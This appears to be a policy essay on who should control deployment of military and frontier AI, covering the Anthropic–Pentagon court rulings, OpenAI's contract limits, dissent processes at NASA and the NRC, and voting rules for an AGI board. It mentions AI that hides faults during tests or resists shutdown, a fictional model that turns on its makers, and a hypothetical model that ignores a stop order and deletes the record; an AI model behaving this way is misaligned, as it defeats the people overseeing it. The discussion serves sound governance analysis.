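Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Congress wrote the first, Section 3252, to address the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that a company doesn't fit that description merely because it openly insists on its contract terms.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered less drastic measures. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment, although the rules assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his order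 to contractors. Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the supplier's motive doesn't matter under this reading.

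Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had given the company adequate notice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

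Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The rulings rest on different laws, so both can stand, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found that the two limits were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court pointed to restrictions in Claude that had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version. Both descriptions may be partly right, because Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered but could train the next one to refuse more.

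The appeals ruling could affect other developers, because most train their models to refuse some requests. If the company in the vehicle example trained its model to give no answer when rain had blurred an image, it would arguably be manipulating the product too. The secretary would still have to find a national security risk, but the company's good intentions wouldn't be a defense.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force. The appeals court had declined to suspend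 it in April, citing the risks of interfering with military AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The military relied on Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In his November interview, Michael said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

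### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It had stayed out of classified work until then because it didn't think its safeguards were ready, so it too had withheld a system it considered unfinished. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", although the contract allows "all lawful purposes".

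| Stated limit | Contract wording | Technical safeguards | Existing law or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased data | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | The Constitution and surveillance laws |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | The same, plus access only through the cloud | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version |
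| No high-stakes automated decisions | Barred where the same rules require a person's approval | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | The rules that require that approval |

The wording on surveillance is the firmest of the three. Two days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added the clause on purchased data, which covers one of Amodei's main examples. It also said intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

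The contract adds little on weapons because it bars only what existing rules already bar. If the Pentagon's directive lets a weapon choose its own targets after senior review, the contract does too. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change. In the published extract, however, only the sentence on testing gives the directive's 2023 date. The sentence on human control refers to department policy without a date, so lawyers could argue over which version applies once the Pentagon revises the directive.

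The technical safeguards may do more. OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers, with filters it can update, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to carry the model on board. That is probably true of a drone that has to work without a radio link. But a weapon that stays connected could receive targets chosen by a model in the cloud, and OpenAI would have to notice and stop this use.

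OpenAI therefore seems to have more power to interrupt a mission than Anthropic had, since it can change its filters while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed in writing to "all lawful purposes." This suggests that officials cared about the written principle at least as much as physical control of the system.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the filters are. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained in a lawsuit, that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was an earlier draft and the final contract doesn't contain the phrase, though a government lawyer had initially confirmed that it was the signed version. In the contract for classified networks, the Pentagon blacked out the entire corresponding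 section.

### What Memorandum 11 requires of vendors

In a June memorandum, the White House turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or secretly change a system they depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Agencies may end a contract "for default", which blames the company, or "for convenience", which doesn't.

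The one-year exceptions can cover testing, urgent operations and sharing intelligence about threats. The head of the agency must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense points out that the exceptions leave room for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the NSA uses. The White House also told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors, which fits Wei and Shu's advice to keep models replaceable.

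It is less clear whether a developer may still limit how agencies use its system. Breaking Defense reads the order as aimed at any company that tries. But the rule against disabling a system concerns a company's capability to prevent its use, and a written promise doesn't give Anthropic that capability. OpenAI's filters look harder to reconcile with the rule because they can block requests, unless the rule allows filters that the government knows about and approves. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis concludes that the White House settled who controls a deployed system, but not whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what it may be used for.

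The memorandum also requires agencies to adopt only reliable AI, and a developer's warning that its model isn't ready would help them do that. The memorandum contains no procedure for giving such a warning. A developer that sees what happened to Anthropic may keep its doubts to itself.

### Contract limits and objections from inside

A contract limit takes effect before anyone knows which mission or officer will be involved. It covers every unit that uses the system, even if the unit's commander is impatient. If the government breaks the limit, the developer can go to court or end the contract, and no employee has to risk a career. An engineer or tester inside the project has none of these powers if the sponsor only has to hear their objections, not act on them.

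A company that limits its system by contract has to write the limit before it knows how the military will use the system, and it may never learn whether the military kept to it. A government tester with access to classified results might notice that the newest version of a vehicle-detection model misses trucks in wet snow, a problem the contract's negotiators probably would not have thought of. The tester could then ask for a week's delay in using that version in that weather. A commander can accept such a narrow objection without putting the rest of the mission in doubt.

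Objectors inside a government agency can also remain after it changes suppliers. When the Pentagon turned to companies that accepted all lawful uses, Anthropic's limits no longer constrained it, but the Pentagon's own testers and engineers could still raise the same doubts about the next company's model, provided they wouldn't lose their jobs for doing so.

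## Scientists and engineers should have a protected way to object

An engineer who works on the vehicle model every day may be the first to notice that it misses trucks in wet snow. That engineer also depends on the project for pay and promotion, so keeping quiet is often safer. People who want to protect objectors ask for a guarantee that an official above the project will read and answer an objection, and that nobody will punish the person who made it. The commander could still deploy the model after hearing the objection, so the engineer would not have a veto.

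Without such guarantees, warnings often stop at the first manager who doesn't want to hear them. NASA admits in its safety presentation *Dissenting Opinions* that it has had accidents in which people held technically sound views that decision-makers never heard. Before the 2008 financial crisis, staff at the New York Federal Reserve noticed problems but were afraid to contradict their superiors, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight in *Stifling Dissent*, its 2020 review of how federal employees can object to policy.

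### The Manhattan Project

The best-known early case is from June 1945, when seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, tried to influence the bomb's first use. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Under the proposal, the United States might then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

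Some of their reasons were technical. They doubted that the first bombs, which would be small and inefficient, could break Japan's will to fight when ordinary bombing was already destroying its major cities. They also expected other countries to catch up within a few years, whatever the United States kept secret. But their main argument was political. They believed a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. They conceded that they had no authority on national policy, but asked for a hearing because they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else did.

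They also wanted the country's highest political leaders to make the decision, not "military tacticians alone". A military censor reworded that phrase to remove the mention of tacticians and inked out another sentence.

Franck took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Stimson may never have seen the report.

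The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, weighed the scientists' views. It had already recommended using the bomb without warning. According to the encyclopedia entry *Interim Committee*, James Byrnes, a committee member, took that advice to President Truman on June 1, ten days before the date on the Franck Report, and Truman reportedly agreed.

The committee's own scientific panel was Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (June 16, 1945), the four reported that their colleagues disagreed about a demonstration. They themselves couldn't think of one that was likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and said they had no special competence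 in political or military problems. On June 21 the committee sided with the panel on using the bomb, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated July 17, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues also signed it. The petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

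A better channel might not have changed the decision. The Interim Committee heard about the proposed demonstration from its own panel and rejected it, and scientists on both sides understood the physics. But the petition to the president had to pass through the general whose project it questioned. Someone with no stake in the outcome should have been able to deliver it.

Some signers may also have been punished for objecting. Two later lists in Army files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these job details, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but many wartime jobs were ending anyway, so the dates alone don't prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

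### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA has one of the most developed systems for raising objections. It created a safety reporting system after losing the shuttle Challenger and added a process for resolving disagreements after losing Columbia. A team member who dislikes a decision can agree to it anyway, disagree but fully support it, or file a formal dissent. Any person or organization may file a dissent, regardless of seniority, according to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA engineers (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023).

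NASA reserves the third choice for serious matters. In NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, "I would not do it that way if it were my decision" is an example of what doesn't qualify. The dissenter decides whether the matter is serious enough, but needs a sound rationale. The process, as NASA sets it out in its rules for spaceflight projects, then works as follows:

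1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to be recorded and resolved formally. One of NASA's technical authorities guides the dissenter through the process.
2. Both sides write a joint memorandum. It lists the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, the likely effects, and what each side recommends. In an emergency they can present all this orally and write it up later.
3. The memorandum goes to the next level of management. The level above that also gets notice, so the first manager can't quietly bury it.
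4. Management decides in writing. The dissenter gets a copy, and the decision becomes part of the project's record.
5. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal to the next level, and eventually to NASA's administrator.

While the appeal continues, a manager may "proceed at risk" if they think it is in the project's interest and have informed the next level of management and technical authority. The right to object is therefore weaker than the concurrence NASA requires for accepting some risks.

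In the vehicle example, the memorandum might help before anyone ruled on it. The engineer and the program manager would have to write down that nobody had compared the model's performance in rain with that of analysts. The commander's superior could order that comparison in a few days without deciding who was right about deployment.

Until 2020, NASA called a formal objection a "dissenting opinion". Stephen Jurczyk, then the associate administrator, changed the name to "formal dissent" because, as NASA (2020) explained to its staff, "opinion" implied that an objection could rest on something other than data. The team that suggested the new name also proposed letting each center make the final ruling on its own dissents. NASA's leaders refused because people would have lost the right to appeal to the administrator. Center directors can now ask headquarters for a faster ruling, and each center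 must keep a list of its dissents and what happened to them.

Asking objectors for data discourages vague complaints, but it can be unfair to someone who objects to an immature system, because often the objection is that nobody has collected the data. An engineer who warns that the vehicle model has never been tried in snow has no snow results to show. Managers should accept a missing test as a sound reason to object. Otherwise, the people who did the least testing will find objections easiest to answer.

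NASA had a formal dissent process during Starliner's 2024 flight, but people still found it hard to object. Thrusters failed on Boeing's new spacecraft as it carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA eventually chose the cautious option and brought the spacecraft home empty. But investigators who interviewed 66 people found that managers' optimism had discouraged dissent, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. One person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

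### How often people object, and what happens to them

The fullest figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants and has a similar process for "differing professional opinions". NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004, or two to three a year, and had decided 24 of them. In a survey, 15 percent of all staff said they would be unwilling to use the process. The NRC found the low figure encouraging, but the unwilling staff may be the ones with the most unwelcome things to report. The figures don't show how many dissenters won.

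People who have used the process are less positive. In 2016 the NRC surveyed employees who had filed, and everyone who answered felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion, according to Utility Dive. Only a handful of people may have answered, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. But in 2000 the inspector general's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* had already reported that staff strongly believed filing would harm their careers. Some cases had also stayed open for years.

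POGO looked at dissent channels in six agencies and found that employees rarely used most of them and often feared retaliation. It found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy. In one, the diplomat David Holmes objected in 2013 to a confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the State Department's leaders reconsidered it. Some former senior officials told POGO that low use could be a good sign, because people may be raising problems informally. The number of filings doesn't show whether fear or informal reporting explains the low use, but a confidential survey of people who decided not to file would help.

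### What protects an objector on a government AI project

NASA policy forbids retribution against dissenters, but legal protection is narrower. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civilian federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Another law gives similar protection to employees of defense contractors if they report to certain people, such as a member of Congress or an inspector general.

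These laws work best when somebody has done something wrong. If the company had faked the vehicle model's results in rain, an engineer who reported it would have a strong claim to protection. If the results were honest and the engineer thought 70 percent was too low, the claim would be much weaker. The engineer could argue that missed vehicles put troops in specific danger, but the program manager would call the objection an ordinary professional disagreement. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints told POGO it was "untested" whether the law protects someone for using a dissent channel.

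Secrecy makes objecting harder because an engineer on a classified project can't lawfully show the test results to a journalist or an outside expert. An inspector general can receive them, but inspectors general mostly look for waste, fraud and rule violations, and don't settle policy disputes. Intelligence agencies have separate whistleblower rules. The Pentagon had no protected channel for policy dissent when POGO published its review, because an attempt in Congress to create one had failed in 2019. A protected dissenter still has to obey lawful orders.

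Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees who report security flaws in AI systems or serious dangers from them. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027. A law that covered serious dangers as well as broken rules would come closer to protecting an engineer who thinks a model isn't ready even though it was tested honestly.

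### Objecting together

Objectors who have no safe channel may seek protection by acting as a group. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, in which it was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. The employees changed their company's policy for several years but had much less effect on the Pentagon, the project's sponsor.

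Government employees have less bargaining power, as a series of letters in 2025 showed. The letters concerned budget cuts and political interference, not AI. Staff at the National Institutes of Health wrote the first in June, and the agency's director met some of them. After employees of the Environmental Protection Agency published a letter, the agency put about 140 people on leave, according to WTTW's *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025). National Science Foundation staff then sent theirs to Congress as an official whistleblower complaint, hoping this would protect them, according to the American Institute of Physics.

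NASA employees described their letter as a formal dissent and cited the agency's promise of no retribution. The dissent process didn't fit the letter well, because NASA designed it for two sides who can agree on the facts of one decision, and the letter challenged changes across the agency. A petition can show leaders that many people are worried, but a signed memorandum about a model's results in wet snow is probably more useful for stopping one version of that model.

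### The cost of objecting and the cost of delay

In a 1945 note, Compton raised an objection that sponsors still make: scientists can oppose using a weapon without answering for the people who die while it goes unused. Hyde and colleagues describe a less serious problem, which they call "churn". An engineer may delay a decision just by threatening to file a dissent, or may keep arguing after losing.

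NASA's process deals with part of this. Filing a dissent doesn't stop work, and the memorandum has to cover the effects of each side's proposal, so an engineer who wants six more months of testing would have to estimate the effects of that delay. Hyde and colleagues also say that churn most often occurs when people remain unhappy with a decision and nobody files. A formal dissent would at least produce a ruling. Objecting may also harm an engineer's career, as the NRC's dissenters say it harmed theirs.

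Another worry is that managers will thank the dissenter, file the memorandum and carry on. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, wrote that the State Department's dissent channel could generously be called a suggestion box, but was more like a shredder. The channel ensures that leaders hear of a disagreement but requires little of them afterward. NASA and the NRC must decide on an objection, which makes it harder to ignore. Putting a disagreement in writing can also help before that decision. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* reports that in other programs, doing so made the disagreement less personal and often settled it before it went any higher.

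But a written ruling still depends on the judgment of the person who makes it. During the Starliner program, witnesses believed that its managers could succeed only if the spacecraft launched. NASA has since acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts influenced engineering decisions. If someone appeals one such manager's decision to another, the second might make the same mistake and explain it carefully. A 2013 study for the NRC, cited by POGO, found that leaders' commitment was probably the most important condition for a dissent process to work, and no procedure can guarantee that commitment.

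If the Pentagon copied NASA's dissent process, it would have to change more than its forms. Under the Pentagon's acquisition strategy, an expert who filed a dissent would be appealing to someone above the program leader who rates their performance. Contractors' engineers would also need access to the process, because they often know the model best. For classified systems, the memorandum would need a reader with the right clearance, some knowledge of machine learning and no responsibility for the schedule. That person would have to work quickly, because if a new model is supposed to be in use within 30 days of its release, an appeal that takes three months will be about a version that the troops have already stopped using.

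## Decisions about the most capable AI should be shared among several bodies

A formal dissent can reach the head of an agency, but one person still makes the final decision. That is tolerable for the vehicle model, because a commander who deploys it too early can stop using it the following week. Some researchers expect governments to sponsor AI that is more capable than people at almost everything, and they think a mistaken deployment of such a system could be permanent. They want several bodies to have to agree before such a system is deployed.

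People who favor sharing these decisions worry partly about accidents. A system that plans better than its operators might hide its faults during tests, or later prevent anyone from switching it off. They also worry about concentrated power, which would be a problem even if the system obeyed every order. Forethought, a research nonprofit, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its paper *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, other Forethought researchers argued that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that loyal AI could replace them.

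Requiring a safety engineer's approval helps prevent accidents, but it does much less to keep one person from gaining too much power, because a model could pass every test and still serve only the person who controls it.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the US government has to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine federal data and supercomputers in one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The stated aim is to speed up science, not to build AI that surpasses people, although the platform has to support large-scale training.

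The secretary of energy sets the priorities and operates the platform. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, an under secretary at the Department of Energy, directs the project, according to AIP. Trump's order sets up no board, vote or separate approval for deployment. The secretary could presumably hold back a model by refusing to run it, but the president could overrule the secretary.

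The secretary must report to the president every year on topics including the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships, but the required topics don't include failed tests or accidents. Congress influences the project mostly through funding. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Lawmakers can keep the project small this way, but they can't easily use an annual budget to hold back one model.

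### The Pentagon's steering committee and assessment team

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the defense authorization act, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer.

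The committee must meet at least every three months. It has to write a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems, study what adversaries may build, and assess how people could override the AI. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee expires 11 months after that deadline.

The committee can't stop a deployment, though some of its members have power over deployments in their other jobs. The vice chairman can block an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's joint review, and the deputy secretary can waive that review. The committee also has no staff or budget of its own. As of the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law doesn't require an announcement.

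The same act requires a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the chief digital and AI officer heads the team, which includes technology and acquisition officials from across the department. The team has until June 2027 to set standards for performance, documentation, testing and ethics. The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028.

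Congress didn't specify what happens to a system that does badly. The team must design a process for approving uses of AI. That process could include refusals, but the secretary would decide how binding they were. To count as major, a system must also have at least 500 users a year and be used for more than research or testing. If only 40 planners used an extremely capable model to design a military campaign, the Pentagon wouldn't have to assess the model under this provision. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

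Neither law names the director of the independent test office, or anyone from Congress or another agency, as a member. The chief digital and AI officer, who leads the assessment team, also has a stake in adoption. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, the current officer, Cameron Stanley, calls the department's GenAI.mil platform, which has up to 2 million weekly users, "a huge win". Many offices take part in the discussion, but their officials all answer to the same secretary.

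### Who would vote on AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It asked for multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies and for top priority in defense supply. It did not specify who would control the resulting AI. The original Manhattan Project is a poor model for that control, since the scientists' petition to the president had to pass through the general who ran the project.

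In the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, company leaders and government officials form an oversight committee after a whistleblower reveals that a company's most advanced model may be working against its makers. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, which eventually exterminates humanity. In the other, it votes 8–2 to slow down. Under a two-thirds rule, the 6–4 vote would have failed. But even in the ending where people keep control of AI, only a very small group controls it. In the organization's later scenario, "AI 2040", the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up.

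Keeping several AGI projects separate is another way to divide power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively guesses that merging Western efforts would be bad because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very unclear. The most detailed plan for a shared project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It tentatively favors a coalition of democracies over an American government project, partly because each member would demand checks on the others. Its author expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

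The voting rules draw on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat worked.

| Plan | Who votes | On what | Majority | Who sees test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
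| "AI 2027" | Company leaders and government officials | Whether to keep using a suspect model | More than half | The committee; the public learns of a leaked memo |
| Forethought's AGI project | Governments, weighted by investment | Deployment, release of the model, limits on its goals | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Not specified |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Members, weighted by expected use | Budgets, contracts, launches and other matters | US votes plus 12.5% for important decisions | Members had free access to technical data |

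In Forethought's plan, the founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies couldn't vote.

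The United States could settle ordinary questions alone and block any major one. To deploy a model, it would need the agreement of at least five of the eight other founders, so any four of them could stop it. However, the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' separate vote and requires only two-thirds of the voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent, and could deploy a model without any ally's consent. The founders' vote is therefore the main protection in the plan and ought to be in the treaty.

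In addition to votes, Forethought proposes measures meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centers once AGI exists. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founding country would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and two-thirds of these countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

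### A five-member board and an unexplained failure

A hypothetical national project has a five-member board representing the sponsor, the military users, the developer, an independent safety office and Congress. In 1,000 trials, the new model disobeys only one instruction to stop. It carries on and deletes the record of the instruction, and nobody can explain why. The sponsor, the users and the developer vote to release the model. The safety member votes no, and so does the member chosen by Congress, who wants another month of tests.

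A simple majority releases the model 3–2. A unanimity rule stops it, as does a rule that requires a majority including the safety member.

The rules also differ in how often they would produce mistakes. The last two columns show the results if each member judges independently and is wrong one time in five, whether the model is dangerous or safe.

| Rule | Who can block | Who can be blamed for a bad release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
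|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Any three members | Those who voted yes, if the votes are on record | 6 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| Unanimity | Any one member | All five | 3 in 10,000 | 67 in 100 |
| Majority with safety veto | The safety member, or any three | Those who voted yes, especially the safety member | 4 in 100 | 22 in 100 |

Unanimity is by far the safest rule, but it would block two-thirds of the safe models. It also lets any member hold out for something unrelated, such as a larger share of the profits. Giving the safety member a veto makes more sense if that member is unusually reliable. If that member is wrong only one time in 20, a board with the veto releases about 1 in 100 dangerous models and blocks about 8 in 100 safe ones. With the same expert and a simple majority, the board would release 3 or 4 in 100 dangerous models and block 3 or 4 in 100 safe ones. Whether the veto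 is worth having depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a delay, and it probably is worth having if the release could be irreversible.

Blame is harder to assign under majority rule. After a 4–1 vote for release, each of the four can truthfully say that changing their own vote would not have stopped it. A safety member with a veto can't say this, because they could have blocked the release alone.

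These figures are right only if the members make mistakes independently. If they all read one summary by the developer, and it leaves out the failed trial, they will probably all approve the model under any voting rule. Each member therefore needs access to the raw test results and to someone who can interpret them. Forethought's plan describes the voting in detail but doesn't cover either kind of access.

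The board also needs a different rule for stopping a model already in use. If stopping it took a unanimous vote, the developer alone could keep a dangerous system running. It would be safer to require broad agreement to start using a model but let one or two members order a temporary halt. Kill switches could allow this if each founder could use one alone, though a founder could then threaten a shutdown to get its way on something else.

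### Deadlock, secrecy and rivals

Shared control can stall decisions, so Intelsat's founders lowered the extra votes needed on some questions, including budgets and launches, from 12.5 to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay the United States but not block it forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. A similar rule would suit an AGI project's budget but not a release, because an unexplained failure is just as dangerous after 60 days. The board could instead set a deadline for investigating the failure and keep the voting rule the same.

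More members also mean more people who could leak secrets or be hacked, and Forethought concedes that an international project could be harder to secure than an American one. Dividing the encrypted weights would make them harder to steal, but wouldn't protect test results, which members have to read. A smaller board with security-cleared technical staff is probably better than keeping the results from the people who vote.

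The executive could also fill a board with its own people. In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* names its four senior officials, including Emil Michael, who heads the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims independently. That would be useful, but a board whose members all work for the president can't do much to limit the president. Congress could choose some members and give them fixed terms. Allied governments could choose others, whom no American official could dismiss.

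Officials in the administration mostly object that rivals won't wait. Stanley has called a unilateral slowdown "the wrong approach", and Kupor argues in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that adversaries would carry on regardless. Forethought replies that allies who pool their money, chips and researchers could get further ahead, which would let them pause for a few months at a dangerous point. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and access to some models if they stopped training their own most advanced models. China seems unlikely to accept those terms from a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

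Whether the objection holds for the five-member board depends on how far behind the rival is. If it would take three weeks to explain the failed trial, the board can wait when the rival is six months behind, but the country could lose its lead if the rival is only a week behind. The board would need its own estimate of that gap, because a sponsor who wants to release the model has a reason to say the rival is close.

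## Who has the knowledge and the incentives to decide well?

Like sponsors, engineers and developers can have reasons to bias an estimate, since engineers may fear blame for an accident and developers may want a sale. The people who know most about a system may also care about different consequences than the people who pay for it. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in companies, and some of their results apply to decisions about unfinished AI systems.

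### When deployment is worth the risk

Suppose a system brings a benefit B if it works and a loss L if it fails, and that it fails with probability p. Deploying it is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and holding it back is worth zero. Deploying it is therefore the better choice when p is below B/(B + L).

Suppose the benefit B is 10 if the system works, and p is the probability that it fails. A sponsor who counts the loss from failure as 10 will deploy whenever p is below 10/20, or 0.5. Scientists who count the loss as 90 will deploy only when p is below 10/100, or 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.5 they disagree, even if they have read the same test report and agree on p. Another test will resolve the disagreement only if it moves p out of that range.

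Suppose there are many projects, each with a probability of failure p that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the true loss from a failure is 40. The sponsor deploys half of the projects, and these fail a quarter of the time on average. Each deployed project yields an average of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40, or −2.5, which is −1.25 when averaged over all projects, including those held back. The scientists deploy a tenth of the projects, with an average failure probability of 0.05. Each of these yields an average of 7.5, or 0.75 over all projects. The best cutoff is 10/50, or 0.2, which yields 1.0 over all projects. The scientists therefore do much better than the sponsor, even though they count the loss as more than twice its true size.

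If the true loss is 10, the sponsor's cutoff is the right one, and the same steps give 2.5 for the sponsor and 0.9 for the scientists.

| Who decides | Deploys when p is below | True loss 10 | True loss 40 | True loss 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | −7.5 |
| Someone who counts a loss of 40 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Scientists | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The sponsor and the scientists decide equally well when the true loss is about 23, so which of them decides better depends on the size of the loss, which is in dispute. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how many trucks troops would fire on by mistake, and partly about values that no test can measure, such as how heavily to weigh the death of a foreign civilian.

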